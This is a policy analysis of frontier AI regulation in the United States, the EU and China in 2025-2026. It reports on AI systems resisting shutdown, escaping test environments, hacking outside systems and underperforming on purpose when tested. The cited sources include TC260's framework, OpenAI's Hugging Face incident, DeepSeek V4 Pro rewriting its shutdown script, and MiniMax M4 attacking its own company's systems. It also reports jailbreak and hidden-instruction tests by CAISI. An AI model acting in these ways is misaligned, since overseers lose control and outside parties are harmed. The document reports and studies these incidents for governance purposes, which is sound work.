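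Trump's position had not changed. In mid-September he rejected calls from company leaders to slow down, telling reporters that "we're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named his opposition as one obstacle to a consensus. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On the same day the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

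Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation but notes that any bill must survive Trump's veto. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. From January 2027, Democrats can block bills that would preempt state laws, and Trump can veto strong federal regulation. Unless they compromise, state laws will remain the main American rules on frontier safety.

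### Money in the elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and most of the money known by early that year supported lighter rules. The largest fund, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The fund supports candidates of both parties who favour a single national framework over state laws, and one of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain the lead in AI.

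The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Its leaders said that laws like his would give China a chance to win in AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Brockman also gave $25 million of his own money in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund allied with Trump. Such gifts may help donors be heard, but the White House had adopted its position on AI regulation before Brockman's contribution became public. The election result is little evidence of whether the spending worked, because Franzen finds no single Democratic mandate on AI and voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party.

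### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 passed while the White House was trying to prevent such laws. Each is weaker than an earlier proposal.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, to undergo yearly audits and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored where people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had a local industry to protect regardless of competition with China.

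Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model when it releases the model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
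- protect employees who report serious risks.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits during negotiations, and Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote. SB 53 legally requires the framework that companies had promised in Seoul, though each company still chooses its own thresholds.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December, days after Trump's order against state laws, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.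 Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must still publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Illinois then adopted an independent audit requirement, which California had dropped. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three laws.

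Lobbying therefore had more effect on what the laws require than on whether they passed. The remaining duties concern disclosure. The provisions dropped in California and New York would have let a state punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, and were also the most likely to delay developers.

### Would a safety law cost the United States its lead?

Complying with the disclosure rules probably has a small direct cost for the companies they cover. Suppose a developer needs 20 full-time specialists, at $500,000 each a year, to write frameworks and report incidents. That would cost $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Many of these companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks and had staff working on them. Start-ups below the threshold escape most of the duties, which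 weakens the argument that a patchwork of state laws would hit them hardest. The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the threshold revenue, so the laws do little to deter a company that expects a large gain from breaking them.

In a race, delay matters more than money, and none of the three laws makes a developer wait for a state's approval before releasing a model. The China argument is stronger against a federal power to block releases, of the kind Amodei and the Senate negotiators proposed, but even then its strength depends on the kind of delay.

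Suppose the American lead is six months and every new model must spend one month in review. If developers keep working on the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. The lead in unreleased models does not change. Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models would also have to wait a month longer for those outputs.

A rule that made American progress 10% slower would reduce the country's lead much more, by about 1.2 months each year. If China kept its pace, a six-month lead would disappear in five years. Opponents of regulation usually argue as if every rule had this effect. To show that a particular rule does, they would need evidence that it slows research itself, for example by taking a large share of a company's computing power or scientists away from new models.

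Nobody appears to have traced a measured slowdown in frontier AI to a safety law. American developers set new records on Epoch AI's index during SB 53's first eleven months in force, through November 2026. This is only weak evidence that the law did not slow them, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it, but it counts against a large effect.

Competition with China can also give American companies a reason to want regulation. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take away their commercial advantage. In September, David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. That suspicion is reasonable for rules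 that would restrict open-weight models or impose high fixed costs on everyone, but it fits the three state laws poorly because their main duties fall on the largest companies.

The clearest case of an American government keeping a frontier model off the market is the Trump administration's ban on Fable 5, which lasted a couple of weeks in June 2026 and also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5. The administration feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that officials had to use export control law because the country had no law on AI safety. Despite the race with China, the administration was willing to hold back a leading American developer when it judged the danger serious enough.

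## The delay of the European Union's AI Act

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. It kept the duties for frontier developers and began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, as planned. Fear of falling further behind the United States and China helped create the demand for a delay. But late technical standards and unprepared national authorities better explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but not those for frontier developers.

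### What the Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based.

High-risk systems are either used for sensitive decisions, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, would have to look for bias in the training data and let a recruiter overrule the tool's ranking of applicants.

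A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

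Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion. By comparison, California's safety law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### The code of practice for frontier developers

The Act requires frontier developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. Thirteen independent experts therefore drew up a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

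Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and tests its models for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules on risk thresholds closely resemble the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that the Commission's AI Office can question a developer's judgement and fine it for breaching the Act.

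The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". TechInformed found no Chinese company on the initial list.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta must still comply with the law, and companies that don't sign the code must show their compliance in some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

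### The pressure for a delay

European governments had worried about competition before the Act was finished. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. The final compromise kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for the largest models.

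The competitiveness argument became much more influential in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on Europe's economy. He found that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and that American developers had built about 70% of foundation models (large general-purpose models) since 2017. He blamed a fragmented market, a shortage of risk capital and heavy regulation, including about 100 EU laws on technology.

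Draghi's main example from the AI Act was the computing threshold for general-purpose models. A year later, in a September 2025 speech, he said the code of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities. He shifted his emphasis to the high-risk rules, calling for a pause until their drawbacks were better understood.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European businesses, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both sets of rules. A Commission spokesman replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Although Mistral had supported the delay, it signed the code of practice weeks later and so accepted the frontier rules.

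The Trump administration aimed much of its criticism at rules that affect large American companies. JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, and a few months later, in spring 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code. Bertuzzi reports that the administration criticised the code again when the Commission endorsed it. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

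### From the proposal to the final law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Under the proposal, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards and guidance they needed, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028.

The European Parliament and the member governments replaced those final deadlines with fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The governments approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

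| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
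| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also makes some permanent cuts:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must only support the development of that understanding.
- Fewer systems count as safety components. A program that shortens waiting times for a lift is exempt, for example, unless its failure would endanger passengers.
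- AI in machinery moves out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.
- More small and medium-sized companies can use simplified paperwork.

Legislators rejected some deeper cuts that the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to abolish companies' duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI and their duty to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The EU's data protection authorities objected to both changes in January 2026, and the final law keeps a weaker version of each duty.

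The postponement will have some lasting effects because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have had this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many others.

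### Enforcement against frontier developers

The 2026 law barely weakened the EU's safety rules for frontier models. It removed the Commission's power to make codes of practice generally valid across the EU, which the Commission had not used for the frontier code. But it also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most products, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own general-purpose models. For these products, the AI Office can inspect developers' offices, order access to their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily revenue.

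The AI Act's duties had applied to frontier developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

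A serious incident had already tested the Act. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been about the timing of that notice.

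Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. A likely difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the European market, while a model can cause damage during internal tests.

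Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people when the new powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

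### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

The legislators' main official reason for the delay was that companies could not yet comply at a reasonable cost. Technical standards turn a broad legal duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific tests, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet that duty. Europe's standards bodies had missed their original 2025 deadline for writing these standards. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for governments, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement.

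This explains the pattern well. Frontier developers already had a finished code of practice and a single regulator, while makers of high-risk systems often had neither standards nor a working national authority. But governments caused some of the lateness they then cited as a reason for delay. Missing standards also can't explain the permanent cuts, such as the weaker duty on staff knowledge.

The concern about small companies is reasonable, because some compliance costs don't shrink with a company's size. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. A start-up with two such systems and revenue of €1 million would spend almost 6% of its revenue on compliance. A company with 20 systems and revenue of €1 billion would spend less than 0.1%. Simplified paperwork addresses this difference more directly than a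 general postponement, which gives the largest companies the same extra time.

Competition with the United States and China is a weaker explanation for which rules were delayed. The law cites competitiveness and innovation but names neither country. Europe had also fallen behind before any of the duties for high-risk systems applied, so those duties could have contributed only by discouraging investment in advance. Delaying them does little for European frontier developers such as Mistral, whose duties as a model developer stay the same. The delay also benefits American and Chinese companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe.

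But Draghi also wanted European industry to adopt AI faster. Lighter rules could help a manufacturer or hospital supplier do so even if Europe never builds a leading model. The exemption for machinery fits this aim particularly well.

American pressure is hard to connect to the Commission's proposal, because the proposal kept the frontier rules that Washington had criticised. Five days after the Commission published it, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was still linking relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Pressure from Washington may have made the Commission more willing to reopen its laws, but it did not determine which parts of the AI Act changed. The survival of the frontier rules isn't strong evidence of European resolve either. Those rules had been in force for months by November 2025, and most of the leading American developers had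 signed the code, so a delay would have freed few companies from obligations they had refused to accept.

### Critics on both sides

More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Digital Omnibus before its publication, calling it "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Much of their criticism concerned planned changes to privacy law, but the delay to the AI Act also leaves people without its high-risk protections until December 2027. If a biased AI system rejects someone for a job or a loan before then, older laws on discrimination and data protection will still apply.

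Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU only gave itself more time. Her criticism is persuasive for the core duties, most of which will still take effect in 2027 and 2028, but it understates the relief for machinery makers and small companies.

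The fixed dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's original plan. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have to either enforce rules that many companies cannot easily follow or postpone them a second time.

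## China's AI strategy and safety rules

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use, although American opponents of regulation usually assume that China is racing towards the same kind of AI as the United States. Several Chinese companies do openly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same opponents usually assume that Chinese developers face no comparable rules, but those developers face more binding rules than American ones, including registration before a public launch. The Chinese rules mainly concern content and barely cover biological weapons or loss of control. In the autumn of 2026 several Chinese developers began to address such risks voluntarily.

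### What the government says it wants

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Its targets are for adoption, with AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, down to specifics such as crop breeding and elder care. A follow-up plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims to select 1,000 companies as models for others.

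The State Council asks for stronger base models, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. A country would also need all of these for a race to AGI, though the State Council doesn't mention AGI. Only one short passage covers safety, and it lists opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms as the dangers.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has similar priorities. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to carry out AI Plus in full, seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The language is competitive, but the goal is a productive economy that doesn't depend on foreign technology.

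China presents itself abroad as the defender of shared AI governance. Premier Li Qiang announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points include help for poorer countries, a central role for the United Nations, and joint work on testing AI risks and sharing information about threats, but no limit on frontier models. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Both proposals would give China more influence over international standards and help its companies reach potential customers, much as the American export programme is meant to help American companies.

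### What the companies say they want

Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a starting point for superintelligence that could improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

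Such statements help to attract investors and researchers, but the companies are also acting on them. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that Tencent is investing heavily in reinforcement learning and plans a much larger successor to Hy4, the model it released in November 2026.

The government's focus on adoption and the companies' pursuit of AGI are compatible. A factory agent that can plan a long task and recover from its mistakes runs on the same kind of general model that a company would build on the way to AGI, so a government that wants such agents everywhere has a reason to support general capabilities. China's priorities may also reflect its shortage of chips. With about a tenth of the world's AI compute, it has more to gain from using existing models well than from trying to outspend the leader. Its priorities could change if it had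 more compute.

### The rules that developers must follow

China has regulated generative AI since August 2023. Before a company offers a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The three American state laws have no such requirement.

The technical standard for this assessment, first published in 2024, lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. A model that passes these tests could still be able to find weaknesses in a power grid's software.

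The registration rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally, although a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it.

| Rule | Date | Main effect on developers | Concern with severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Little; mostly content |
| Labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content | None |
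| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | No new duties | General support for monitoring AI risks |
| Draft export controls | Proposed in October 2026 | Ban on exporting AI that generates malware; limits on AI tools that find software flaws | Cyberattacks |

The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI, but *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes this as a policy signal that creates no binding obligations for developers. The draft export controls come closer to a rule on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that officials justified them by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

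According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has added to these rules by advising that the provider of a software-based AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Officials have also announced legislation on AI's whole life cycle, which could eventually cover training and internal use.

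Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite compulsory registration. This shows that a country can have both approval rules and a fast-moving AI industry, which counts against the argument that any review before release would make a country fall behind. It is weak evidence about the effect of safety tests, which could take longer than content tests.

### A government framework that warns of loss of control

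The most detailed official discussion of severe risks is in the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It comes from TC260, a national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the 2025 edition could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations.

The 2025 edition already included a principle on preventing loss of control. In the 2026 edition, TC260 describes specific incidents in which some models changed or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others performed worse on purpose after recognising a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 adds that AI shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this outruns human foresight and control.

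TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain. Chinese officials can therefore describe American chip policy as a threat to AI safety, while American officials defend it as protection against dangerous Chinese AI.

Official views differed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the July conference in Shanghai, found that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. It also judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support. The September framework suggests that judgement was too pessimistic,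 though TC260 can publish a warning far more easily than the CAC can enforce a limit.

### Voluntary promises and red lines

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what they do. Most of these promises resemble the ones companies made in Seoul. But the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for severe risk or to stop developing a model that crossed one.

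Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and approval. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model reaches it should stop until it can reduce the danger.

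Researchers at the laboratory then tested leading models from several countries against the framework and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The researchers couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

### DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights but will decide separately whether to run a model on its own servers and whether to let people download it.

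That distinction is important because filters on a company's servers don't travel with the weights. DeepSeek therefore plans to test every model it intends to release openly without those filters, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the results place a model in one of three levels for each area:

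- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can release its weights after the usual safety tests.
- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. It needs additional analysis, stronger safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

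A new DeepSeek model that is slightly better at hacking than any open-weight model would be in L2. If another company then released the weights of an even better hacking model, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without becoming any safer. This has some logic, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download a more capable one. But it also lets a competitor's recklessness lower DeepSeek's own standard, and if every developer adopted the same rule, each release would make the next one easier. The promises made in Seoul did not depend on what rivals do.

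DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice, and the policy's title uses the EU's term "systemic risk". DeepSeek probably wrote the policy partly with European regulators in mind. If so, the EU's AI Act, which critics blamed for holding Europe back, has influenced how a Chinese competitor handles severe risks.

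### What the tests have found

Until recently, Chinese developers published little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer.

Chinese institutions have run their own safety tests on AI models, though they often withhold the details. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It put one in the safest category, three in low risk and nine in medium risk, which leaves two in a worse category. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model and developers had little reason to compete on safety. In February 2026, CAICT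 added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

American government testers at CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common method of getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American models. CAISI's job includes assessing foreign competitors, so its choice of tests may not be neutral, but it is hard to attribute differences this large to that choice alone. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in 2026 measured its hacking ability, and a low score on them doesn't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous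 request.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety practices. In December 2025 it gave the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu a D, up from an F in July, and Alibaba a D−. Among American companies, xAI also got a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of any company, a C+.

In 2026, DeepSeek paid for a more thorough test of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, states that DeepSeek agreed the testers' fee in advance and could not review or veto the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without those filters. *DeepSeek tests whether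 V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that the testers found improvements but also ways to bypass the safeguards.

In early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving across the models Concordia AI monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the headlines of its *AI Safety in China*. By August, Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold.

### Holding back capabilities

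In late 2026, several Chinese companies gave up some capability for safety. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited cybersecurity data in training Hy4. Tencent published an 81-page report on the model with outside tests of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews.

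Tests of its M4 model gave MiniMax an especially direct reason for caution. The model broke published encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and combined software flaws to attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

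Strongly competing companies took these steps, which is evidence against the idea that competition always reduces safety. However, the companies gave up fairly little, because most customers want a model that writes good code and don't need one that breaks into networks. Moonshot kept its model's general coding skills, even though they also help with hacking.

The Communist Party has its own reason to favour such restraint, because it does not want AI that nobody controls. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that when President Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in July 2026, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. The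 staged and restricted releases since then fit that forecast, but DeepSeek's renewed commitment to open weights is a reason to doubt that a general ban is near.

### How China reads American warnings

China responded with suspicion when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for developers to slow down. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

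Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) set out the accusation in more detail on 18 September. Global Times is a Party-owned newspaper, and the analysts it interviewed for the article all worked at Chinese institutions. It made three main points:

- Anthropic's actions contradicted its warnings. The company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion and had agreed to buy enormous amounts of computing power.
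- Compulsory tests and audits would burden newcomers more than the leaders, who could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one.
- Amodei wanted to keep chip controls and act against distillation while asking China to accept limits on its pace.

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it looks, because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too has to prepare for the possibility that they won't. The third point deserves more weight. Mutual restraint is worth less to China than to the United States if the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls. In an assurance game, a state that gains less from mutual restraint needs more confidence that the other side will hold back too. China could therefore reject this proposal even if it took the dangers seriously.

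Global Times barely discussed whether those dangers were real. It published its investigation four days after TC260's framework, in which Chinese experts warned of models that deceive evaluators and resist shutdown. By December it was praising Chinese companies for delaying the release of model weights on security grounds. State media evidently object more to American companies deciding who should exercise restraint than to restraint itself.

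Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that, oddly, President Trump and Beijing both opposed the slowdown. Each side suspected that restraint would favour the other. Trump argued that the slowdown would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the familiar story of a race to superintelligence is largely unsupported. He sees plenty of evidence that the Chinese government wants economic growth and practical uses of AI, but little that it has committed to such a race. He also fears that if American leaders cut safeguards and restrict China because they believe in a race, Chinese leaders will have more reason to start one, and cooperation on shared dangers will become harder.

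The AI Plus targets support his view, as does the absence of any publicly known Chinese state project to build superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that claims about a Chinese lead seldom specify what China would lead in. A better benchmark score does not give a country the capacity to build drones, and a country can lead in models but trail in factories and energy. He also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

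The best reply is that companies can race without a government declaring a race. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, their models trail the American ones by months, and American developers already lose customers to them. A dangerous model would be just as dangerous if its developers had meant to sell it to factories. A secret state programme would also not appear in a published adoption plan, although one large enough to reach the frontier would need many of the chips that China lacks.

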